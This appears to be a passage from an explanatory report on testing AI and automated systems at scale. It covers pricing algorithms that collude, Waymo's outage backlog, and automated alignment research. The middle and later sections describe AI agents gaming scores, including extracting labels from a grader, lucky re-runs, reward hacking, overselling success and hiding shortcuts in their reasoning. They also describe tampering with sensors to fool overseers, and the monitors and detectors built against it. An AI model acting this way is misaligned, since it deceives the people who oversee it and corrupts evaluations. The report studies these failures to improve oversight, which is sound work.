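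*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) concludes that the German results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms learned to collude. *Algorithmic collusion* rated the 2020 draft as only weak evidence of this. The more cautious reading seems right, because the researchers could not examine the software, and prices can rise without collusion. If one station always matches its rival's price cuts, the rival has little reason to make them, even if neither program has learned to cooperate. In either case, drivers pay more, and a station owner who judged the software by profits would have been satisfied with it.

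### How pricing programs can learn not to compete

Automated pricing is common in other markets too. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015. Calvano's team had also simulated competing firms that set prices with Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error.

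A Q-learning program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation, such as the prices that both firms charged the day before. It usually picks the price with the highest score but sometimes tries another. After each day it updates the score of the price it chose:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (today's profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much tomorrow's profit counts compared with today's.

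Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price. A station that undercuts its rival earns €1,800 that day. The rival then cuts its price too, and both earn €400 a day for five days before prices recover. If the daily discount factor δ is 0.9, keeping the price high forever is worth 1,000/(1 − 0.9) = €10,000. Undercutting once is worth about €8,600, because the price war costs more than the first day's gain. A program with enough experience of such price wars will therefore keep its price high.

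Undercutting every day would be worth €18,000 if the rival never responded, so the high price depends on the threat of retaliation. Fast software strengthens that threat, because a rival that matches the cut within minutes removes almost all of the first day's gain. Undercutting is then worth about €7,200.

In the simulations, the programs learned to set prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival's price cut for a limited time. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they could not send each other messages. They needed a long time to learn, which fits the year's delay in Germany. But nobody knows whether the German stations used this kind of software. The method a2i published seems closer to learning from rivals' past responses than to experimenting with different prices.

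Pricing agents built on large language models may not need as long. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that these agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, partly to avoid starting a price war. Small, apparently harmless differences in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. In another simulation, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that each sold several products divided the market between them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out another practical drawback of older programs, which is that competitors might exploit them.

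If real markets behave the same way, a trial covering a whole market could detect the price rise in much less than a year. But a firm could change the result by rewording its instructions, so the results for one version might not be much help in predicting the effect of the next.

### Job-search help that partly displaced other people

A trial on one petrol station would miss the effect because it includes too few adopters. A trial can also exaggerate a benefit if the people who receive help take something from the comparison group. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 job seekers and 400 vacancies. In one town, half of the job seekers get help with their applications:

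| | Found work with help | Found work without help | Total who found work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town with no help | – | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 |
| Town where half get help | 250 of 500 (50%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 400 |

In the second town, the help raises the chance of finding work by 10 percentage points for those who get it and lowers it by 10 points for everyone else, so a trial in that town alone would suggest that the help raises the chance by 20 points. If the town helped all 1,000 people, 400 would still find work.

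Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, could detect this with an experiment on job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in 235 local labour markets in France. They randomly chose whether to offer the help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the eligible people in each market, and then randomly chose which people would get the offer. They could then compare people without help in markets where many others had it with similar people in markets where nobody did, a group that an ordinary trial lacks.

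Eight months later, people who had received the offer were significantly more likely to have stable jobs than those who had not. But the gains did not last, and Crépon and colleagues found that they came partly at the expense of eligible people who received no help. This displacement was greatest where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers, and where jobs were scarce. The researchers concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

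An AI system that writes job applications might have a similar effect. Its early users could get more interviews and reasonably conclude that it works, though it might not increase the number of jobs.

### When many cars need help at once

A failure can also occur when many users need the same limited resource at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request remote confirmation before going.

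Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day. But so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up, and some added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour between them. If a power cut affects 100 cars and each makes five requests an hour, the workers have to answer 500 and can keep up. If it affects 200 cars, they get 1,000 requests an hour and fall behind by 400. After an hour, a new request will wait

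400 / 600 = 2/3 of an hour, or 40 minutes

Doubling the number of cars has made a short wait long enough to block a street. Testing one car at a dark traffic light thousands of times would not reveal this, because a worker would always be free to answer. Waymo's good crash record couldn't reveal it either, because crash counts leave out stalled cars that nobody hits.

The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo cars stopped almost 1,600 times during the power cut. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five were crowding the junction outside his home. Some of the cars were blocking each other, according to a Stanford CIS commentary, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first. That may be difficult for a remote-assistance system that handles each car separately.

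The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, phoned a Waymo chief executive to ask the company to remove the cars, Lightsource reports. Waymo paused its service, though it is unclear whether the call was the reason. Meanwhile, one of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

According to SFCTA, the city's transport authority, Waymo apologised at a public hearing in March 2026 and agreed with officials that it relied too much on first responders to move disabled cars. The company had already said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog in another power cut, but other events can also affect many cars at once. KQED reports that after Waymo cars disrupted traffic again during the Fourth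 of July celebrations, Lurie asked the state to require proof that driverless cars can cope with large crowds and unusual traffic.

### Testing and limiting effects at scale

The most direct remedy is to randomise whole towns or markets, as the French experiment did. Researchers could introduce pricing software at every petrol station in some towns and none in others. But people in the same town share its employers, roads and weather, so adding more of them gives less new information than adding another town. If each town has m people, the trial is worth roughly as much as an ordinary trial with this many people:

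total people / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike outcomes are within a town, from 0 for no more alike than elsewhere to 1 for identical. With 40 towns of 500 people and a ρ of 0.05, the trial has 20,000 people but gives only as much information as about 770 people with independent outcomes. Doubling the number of people in each town raises this to about 785, while doubling the number of towns raises it to about 1,540.

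Researchers could randomise pricing software across Germany's many local petrol markets, but they couldn't do the same with a single national stock market. Effects also spread between towns when drivers from one fill up in another. A company that operates in only one city could switch a system on and off in random weeks, but that would not detect an effect that takes a year to appear. An experiment on pricing software might also deliberately make drivers in some towns pay more for petrol.

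Simulations with many agents can look for these effects before they cause harm. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets and look for any that punish a rival's price cuts. The result would depend on which rivals the authority simulated, and stations rarely reveal what software they use. Fish and colleagues' results also suggest that the authority would have to test the exact instructions a firm planned to give a language model. A simulation of Waymo's fleet could have revealed the backlog, but only if it had included an outage of a third of the city's traffic lights.

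A cap on market share would limit how many people one faulty system can affect. In the invented example, two companies with 100 cars and ten remote workers each could keep up with requests. But their cars might still all stop at once if both companies relied on the same mobile network.

A national cap would be much less useful for pricing software. Only about 20% of German stations seem to have adopted it, yet margins rose where all the local rivals had adopted it. If 20% of stations adopted the software at random, both stations would still use it in 4% of two-station markets. A cap would therefore have to apply to each local market. It would also have to cover competing products, because the German study doesn't show that the stations used the same one.

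Authorities can also monitor totals, such as average margins across a market. Totals were of little use for judging Waymo's safety because its cars drove such a small share of a city's miles, but they become more useful as a system spreads. Germany's price database made the petrol study possible, but it may also have contributed to the problem by letting pricing software detect a rival's price cut almost immediately.

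It is often hard to tell why a total has changed. The German research institute DICE reports that petrol margins rose by about six cents a litre after a new fuel-price regulation took effect. Diesel prices had already risen sharply because of the Iran conflict, and the researchers could not reliably measure the change in diesel margins over such a short period. Even a clear result may come too late to prevent harm. The first draft of the petrol study appeared about three years after the software became widely available. Authorities may also be unable to reverse the increase. Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law, even if prices rise as a result.

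## AI research and coding agents graded by a score

The effect of petrol pricing software took about a year to appear, but an AI agent that trains models or writes code can often get its score within hours. It is also clear which method or program produced the score. This makes it practical to accept an agent's work based on its results, even thousands of times. The weak point is the measurement, because an agent that can keep trying may find ways to raise the score without doing the task.

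### A research problem with a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic set AI agents to work on an open problem in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The problem is how to supervise systems more capable than ourselves, which people may one day have to do. Researchers study a stand-in for it, in which a small, weak language model supervises the training of a larger, stronger one.

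In the main task, the weak model labels which of two chatbot answers it predicts people would prefer, and many of its labels are wrong. A strong model that learned to copy those labels exactly would do no better than the weak model, but it may already have the knowledge to do better with the right training. The agents had to find such a training method without seeing the correct labels.

Their score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

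PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak labels, and the best accuracy is what the same model reaches after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 75%, and the strong model trained on correct labels gets 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75.

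Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, because two people can't work 800 hours in a week and they were tuning existing methods.

The agents shared findings and code, and the researchers gave each one a different, loosely described direction to explore. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas and ended with lower scores.

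Most of their methods were simple, but Wen and colleagues called a few "alien". One of these, Overlap Density, decides which of the weak model's labels to trust. The strong model first turns each example into a list of numbers, so that examples it treats as similar get similar numbers. The method then favours a label if:

- a simple classifier trained on other examples can predict it from those numbers
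- the most similar examples have the same label
- many other examples are close by
- the weak model was fairly sure of the label but not certain, ideally about 89% sure.

The strong model trains only on the half of the examples with the best combined scores. The rough idea is that a label is more likely to be wrong if it disagrees with the labels of similar examples. This method reached a PGR of 0.75.

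### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents also found ways to score well that didn't involve learning from a weak teacher. When the task was to check answers to maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. When it was to check computer programs, they worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which models were more often right. They also wrote tests for the programs and ran them, which would be useful to a customer who wanted working software but bypassed both the teacher and the student.

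Other tricks exploited the scoring. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same method give slightly different models. Some agents ran a method many times, kept the model that scored best by luck, and used it to train the next one.

Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring service by submitting their predictions, changing a single one and submitting them again. If the score rose, the new label was right, and if it fell, the old one was. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

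The researchers had tried to prevent such shortcuts, for example by balancing the correct and incorrect programs at each level of difficulty. None of them predicted the tricks the agents found, and when the researchers fixed some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work. With any more practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

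The main result came from the chatbot task, which the researchers had chosen because it was harder to cheat on. But the agents could check their score on its test data as often as they liked, so 0.97 probably overstates how good their best method was.

Results on new problems are better evidence. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods from the chatbot task on the maths and coding tasks, changing only their settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse for code.

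The researchers also took a method that had a PGR of 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within random variation. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out what the model already knew, since they tried only one simple way of asking it. That may be right, but they have no successful result at this scale yet, and they did not report trying the best method on Sonnet 4.

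People can still understand the agents' methods, and checking a method takes far less time than inventing it. Wen and colleagues expect this to change if developers reward agents only for outcomes, because the agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. Such ideas are one of the main worries about automating safety research. The researchers suggest also training agents to make their work understandable.

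### A follow-up with hidden tests

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger study with better protection against cheating. The agents, now running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten problems in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and obeying harmful instructions hidden in documents. For each problem, a team of five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

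For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what percentage a method had closed of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They combined three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 81% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another gets 9%, compared with an ordinary average of 41%. An agent therefore can't do well by specialising in one benchmark.

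The agents never saw the test questions, and they weren't told that each problem also had a hidden benchmark. They had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its result. Another AI model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

The top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and generally did well in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the result. Anthropic says the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem.

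The agents also beat the proposals of 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers attempted. However, the researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

The chosen methods probably also made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Scores on a test of this fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed the researchers' check because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. No single drop was conclusive, but if the methods had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be only about 1 in 1,000.

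Using several benchmarks mattered a great deal. When a team optimised for just one benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second benchmark for the same problem. On a third, it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9%.

A single benchmark can also reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a model can avoid helping with harmful requests by refusing every request. In one experiment on harmful requests, methods that made models refuse too much closed 95.2% of the gap, while acceptable methods closed 43.1%. In the worst cases, models answered only 6% of harmless requests.

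After the experiments, a monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had re-run a method hoping for a luckier score. Others copied a benchmark's format into the training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked.

### Why a heavily optimised score is weaker evidence

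Re-running a method until it scored well by chance broke the rules, but choosing the best of many legitimate methods also selects for luck. Chen and colleagues point out that their best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150.

Suppose the true accuracy of different methods varies with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each method takes a test of about 200 questions, which adds random error with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If both follow a bell curve, the true advantage we should expect from a method is only a quarter of its measured advantage:

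true advantage = measured advantage × 2² / (2² + 3.5²) ≈ measured advantage × 0.25

The best score rises as agents try more methods, but most of the rise is luck:

| Methods tried | Best score, in points above average | Expected true advantage | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| 150 | 10.7 | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 15.5 | 3.8 | 11.7 |

A longer search still finds better methods on average, but the score becomes a worse guide to how much better they are. Testing the winner on new questions removes this error, because luck on the old questions doesn't carry over.

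Selection also favours methods that exploit a flaw in the test. Suppose that out of 10,000 methods, 100 exploit a flaw and score above 95%, while only 10 others score that high without exploiting it. The chance that a method exploits the flaw is 1% if it is chosen at random, but 100/110, or 91%, if it is chosen from those above 95%. Testing on new questions won't reveal the problem if they have the same flaw. Wen and colleagues found that the agents' shortcuts in maths and coding also worked on harder test problems from a different source or difficulty level.

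Chen and colleagues checked how well high scores carried over by auditing methods from different parts of the ranking for two problems. The table gives their Petri scores, from 1 to 10, where lower is safer:

| Method | Deception | Obeying hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
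| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Audit results improved from the methods with the lowest benchmark scores to those in the middle, but little or not at all from there to the top. We would expect this if the highest scores were partly due to luck or to quirks of the benchmarks, but eight methods are too few to be sure.

An outside test also loses some of its value when agents optimise for it. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours it raised the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is weaker evidence of safe behaviour than a similar score in the main study would have been, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for Petri, which the main study used to check the agents' work.

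### Coding agents that cheat

Coding agents often work towards a similar score, the number of automated tests their program passes. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported frequent reward hacking in 2025. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes results in which agents cheated in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the instructions made no difference, and when the instructions asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended, agents cheated in 95% of runs.

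It can be hard to tell whether an agent cheated or solved a task in an unusual way. Developers get around this by setting impossible tasks, where an agent can pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, gives these rates:

| Impossible task | Model | Ordinary instructions | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
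| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

These figures measure what a model does when it has no honest way to succeed, so we can't infer from them how often it cheats in ordinary work.

Cheating on solvable tasks can greatly inflate a score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity problems. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% after excluding passes that involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. The strictest warning against cheating reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when warned. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for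 cheating cheated* that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

Stronger controls can show how much of a score came from looking up answers. When the coding-tool company Cursor ran Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark, the pass rate was 91.2% under ordinary conditions and 82.0% under strict ones. On another benchmark, Cursor's own model relied so much on known fixes that the company no longer considered the model's score under ordinary conditions reliable.

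Seriously misleading reports of success seem to be much rarer in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge found that agents severely oversold their success, either blatantly or with serious consequences, in 1.8% of sessions from a public dataset and 0.1% of Transluce's own. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it could not convert.

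These rates leave out milder exaggeration and anything the judge could not detect from a session's record. The rate also depends a lot on who is using the agents and for what. Even so, a rate of 1.8% would mean 18,000 seriously misleading reports in a million sessions.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on 25 private scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

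Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. These figures are uncertain (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

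These results are good evidence that some new models cheat less in tests, but weaker evidence about real work, because newer models may be better at recognising tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. Adding this to the instructions reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%.

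In the same tests, Fable 5.2 sometimes misdescribed its solutions so convincingly that the author at first thought the grader had made a mistake. It also exploited known flaws in a standard coding task. The author calls these findings tentative because they came from a couple of days' work.

According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic also found signs in 43% of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 that recognising a test had influenced one of the model's choices, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic doesn't say how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look better or worse, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement in cheating rates will carry over to ordinary use.

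Cheating may also be more common when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. When the record showed a teammate's successful cheat, 94% did. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated.

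Keeping agents apart would prevent this, but it would also make them less productive. When Chen and colleagues stopped agents working on sycophancy from sharing findings with each other, the team closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%, though the comparison used only one run of each kind. A compromise might be to remove cheats from the shared record, since labelling them as rejected seems to do too little.

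### New tasks, hidden tests and replication

Hidden tests are useful when a program could pass the visible ones by memorising the answers. Suppose an agent has to write a program that adds two numbers, and the only visible test is 2 + 3. A program that always answers 5 will pass. If a sound program passes the hidden tests 95% of the time and a memorising one passes 5% of the time, then passing them has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of the program being sound, compared with about 1 for passing the visible test.

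*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests helped little in detecting cheating, while an AI judge that read the work did very well in clear cases. One reason may be that honest programs with mistakes also fail hidden tests, so a failure is enough reason to reject a program but not enough to show cheating.

Hidden tests also become less reliable if people keep using the results to choose between methods, because they gradually select for luck on those tests. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to decide which methods to audit with Petri, so in the main study the Petri results were a less biased test of the winning methods than the benchmark results. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers don't end up training models on them.

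Designers can also look for flaws before an agent does. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight kinds of flaw that recur in benchmarks, turned them into a checklist, and built a system that uses coding agents to search benchmarks for such flaws. The nine agents in the weak-to-strong study found tricks that nobody had predicted, so a checklist of past tricks will probably miss some new ones. Other researchers are developing ways to detect measurement tampering, in which a system makes the measurements of an outcome look good without achieving the outcome.

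Independent replication is a harder test because another team will use different data, models and code. A method that depends on one dataset's quirks will probably fail, as one of the agents' methods did on coding. Anthropic has published the code for both of its studies, so other teams could test the winning methods on problems that neither the agents nor Anthropic had used.

People can also read what an agent writes while it works. The monitor that found the 39 cheating attempts relied partly on the agents' reasoning, where they often described their plans. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating but warns that this may not hold for future models.

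Training can make this evidence less reliable. On 13 October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. It also openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, which could easily have looked like a success. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

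## A guarded diamond: outcomes known only through sensors

People who suspect that a coding agent has cheated can open its files and run new tests. Checking is harder when all the evidence about an outcome comes from instruments that the AI could interfere with. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore this problem through a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond. They wrote the paper for the Alignment Research Center, which was looking for training methods that would still work on systems far more capable than people.

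### The vault and the camera

The diamond sits in a vault full of machinery for stopping thieves. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the machinery well, so an AI system does it for them:

1. A trained model, the predictor, takes the latest footage and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera would show if the system carried out that plan.
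2. People rate the predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings.
3. A search program tries many plans and carries out one whose predicted footage gets a high rating.

People can follow some of these plans, such as closing a door when a thief approaches. Many others are too complicated, so people can judge them only by the footage.

One complicated plan might stop the thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture of it. The footage shows a diamond on its pedestal in both cases, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of which plan the system used. The search program could choose the false picture without any intent to deceive, because it selects only for highly rated footage. It might even find false pictures more easily. In a comment on *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, a reader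 argued that controlling an observation is easier than controlling the rest of the situation.

The thief might also use a technology that nobody understands. Cotra explained in the same discussion that a solution should still work in that case, because people can understand the result, a missing diamond.

### What more sensors can do

The obvious remedy is to install more sensors. Suppose the search program considers 10 million plans, of which 100 really protect the diamond. Suppose also that one plan in 100 fools any given sensor, independently of the others, and that the program picks at random from the plans that look good on every sensor:

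| Sensors | Plans that fool all of them | Chance that the chosen plan protects the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 3 | 10 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.1 on average | 99.9% |

Four sensors almost solve the problem, but only because each one has to be fooled separately. If they all send their data through one recorder, and one plan in 10,000 takes control of it, 1,000 plans will fool every sensor, and the chance that the chosen plan protects the diamond will never rise above 9%, however many sensors there are. A more capable system might also be better at fooling each sensor. If one plan in 10 fooled any given sensor, the owners would need seven independent sensors to reach a 99% chance.

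Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they call this "at best an empirical contingency" because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat the sensors. They also think it is dangerous to depend on adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. A person who visits the vault counts as another sensor, and in the worst case the system could incapacitate the visitor and write the inspection report itself.

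### Asking the system what happened

If the predictor can forecast what a hijacked camera will show, its calculations presumably contain information about the hijacking. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask whether people could train an additional part of the model, the "reporter", to use this information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

People can't label the hard cases correctly, so they would have to train the reporter on easy ones, such as clumsy break-ins, and hope it also answers truthfully about hard ones. But training could produce either a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's information into an answer, or a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person would reach from the footage. Both answer correctly about a clumsy break-in. If a sophisticated plan replaces the diamond with a perfect picture, the direct translator answers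 that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

Mistakes in the training data would favour the human simulator. Suppose people wrongly label 10 of 1,000 videos. A direct translator's answers will differ from those 10 labels, while a human simulator can match all 1,000 and score better. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters score the same, so the score is no reason to prefer the truthful one. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines someone asking a language model of the untruthful kind for a superintelligent insight. The model delights the questioner by answering that their "outgroup" causes all problems.

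Christiano and colleagues considered improving the data by having one person secretly tamper with the vault and then label the video, knowing what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the tamperer uses number 9. Someone watching the video might check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that nothing was wrong. A reporter that imitated this observer would give a wrong answer in training, and a direct translator would do better.

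But a reporter could also imitate a more careful observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would answer every training question correctly and still fail when the system used a weakness that no person could find. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough in the worst case. They reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, so their argument doesn't show that failure is likely. They find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, but have no argument that it would.

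### Experiments on measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the thought experiment into a test that researchers could run. They built four sets of examples, each with several measurements of one outcome:

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Example of a false success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | A diamond is still in a simulated vault after a short program has run | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | The program leaves a hard rock in the vault and overwrites the other two measurements |
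| Stories | An AI system in a story makes its target profit | An auditor looks at the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses transactions | The system forges the website and the transactions |
| Text | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | The edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and references to films | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Programs | A program is correct | The program's test results | A program meant to add two numbers doubles the first one, and the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

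In each dataset, some examples are "trusted", meaning that the measurements are known to be right. They stand for the simple plans that people can follow. The rest are "untrusted", meaning that the measurements may be wrong. The training data for the diamond contain 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted examples. In 40% of the untrusted examples, all the measurements indicate that the diamond is there, and it is. In another 10%, they all indicate that it is there, but it is gone. A detector has to separate these two groups without seeing the true answer for any untrusted example.

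Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to tell from its internal calculations whether an apparent success was genuine. Their most successful method overall uses examples of failed tampering. If the shine measurement indicates a diamond and the hardness measurement doesn't, something has probably interfered with one of them. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish these contradictory examples from the trusted ones, hoping it would also recognise cases in which the tampering had succeeded completely.

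They tried several other methods. "Dirtiness probing" trains a probe to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that the false successes will look least like the trusted ones. Another method removes the information about whether all the measurements were positive, then trains a probe on the trusted examples. "Exclusion fine-tuning" keeps training the model to predict each measurement, but leaves out the untrusted successes when training it to predict whether all of them will be positive. If the model computes whether the diamond is there before it predicts the measurements, its overall prediction might then come to depend on the diamond rather than the tampering.

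The researchers compared these methods with two simple baselines, one trained on the trusted examples alone and the other on the measurements from both sets. As an upper bound, they trained a probe on the true answers, which would not be available in practice. They used AUC to score how well each detector ranked genuine successes above false ones.

On the diamond dataset, four methods beat the baselines. Probing for evidence of tampering had an AUC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The paper is inconsistent about how these compare with the ceiling. They fall well short of it in the results section but almost match it in the discussion.

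The results on the other datasets were less encouraging. On the stories, the ceiling was close to perfect and no method came near it, though the probe for evidence of tampering clearly beat the baselines. Probes trained on the trusted examples alone scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank the false successes above the real ones. On the text dataset, the tampering probe again beat the baselines but fell far short of the ceiling. On the programs, no method beat the baselines.

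A detector with an AUC of 0.93 may be less accurate than it sounds. Suppose the scores of genuine and false successes follow bell curves of equal width. If the detector lets through only 5% of the false successes, it will also reject about a third of the genuine ones. It could still be useful, because if 20% of apparent successes are false, as in the diamond data, only about 2% of those that pass will be false. But a system trained to get past the detector would search for the kind of plans that make up that 2%.

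Roger and colleagues did not test this, because they created the tampering themselves instead of training a system to tamper. Their best method also needs examples of tampering that partly failed. A capable system has a strong incentive to avoid producing these, so people might have to make them by hand. The text and program datasets contain no strong evidence of failed tampering, which may be why the method did worse on them. The method also can't distinguish tampering by the AI system from tampering by someone else that the system successfully resisted.

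### Detecting a different mechanism

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the diamond problem, proposes examining how a predictor arrives at the prediction that every camera will show a diamond. Ordinarily, it predicts this because the diamond is there. If it makes the same prediction for a different reason, a detector could flag the anomaly without identifying the trick.

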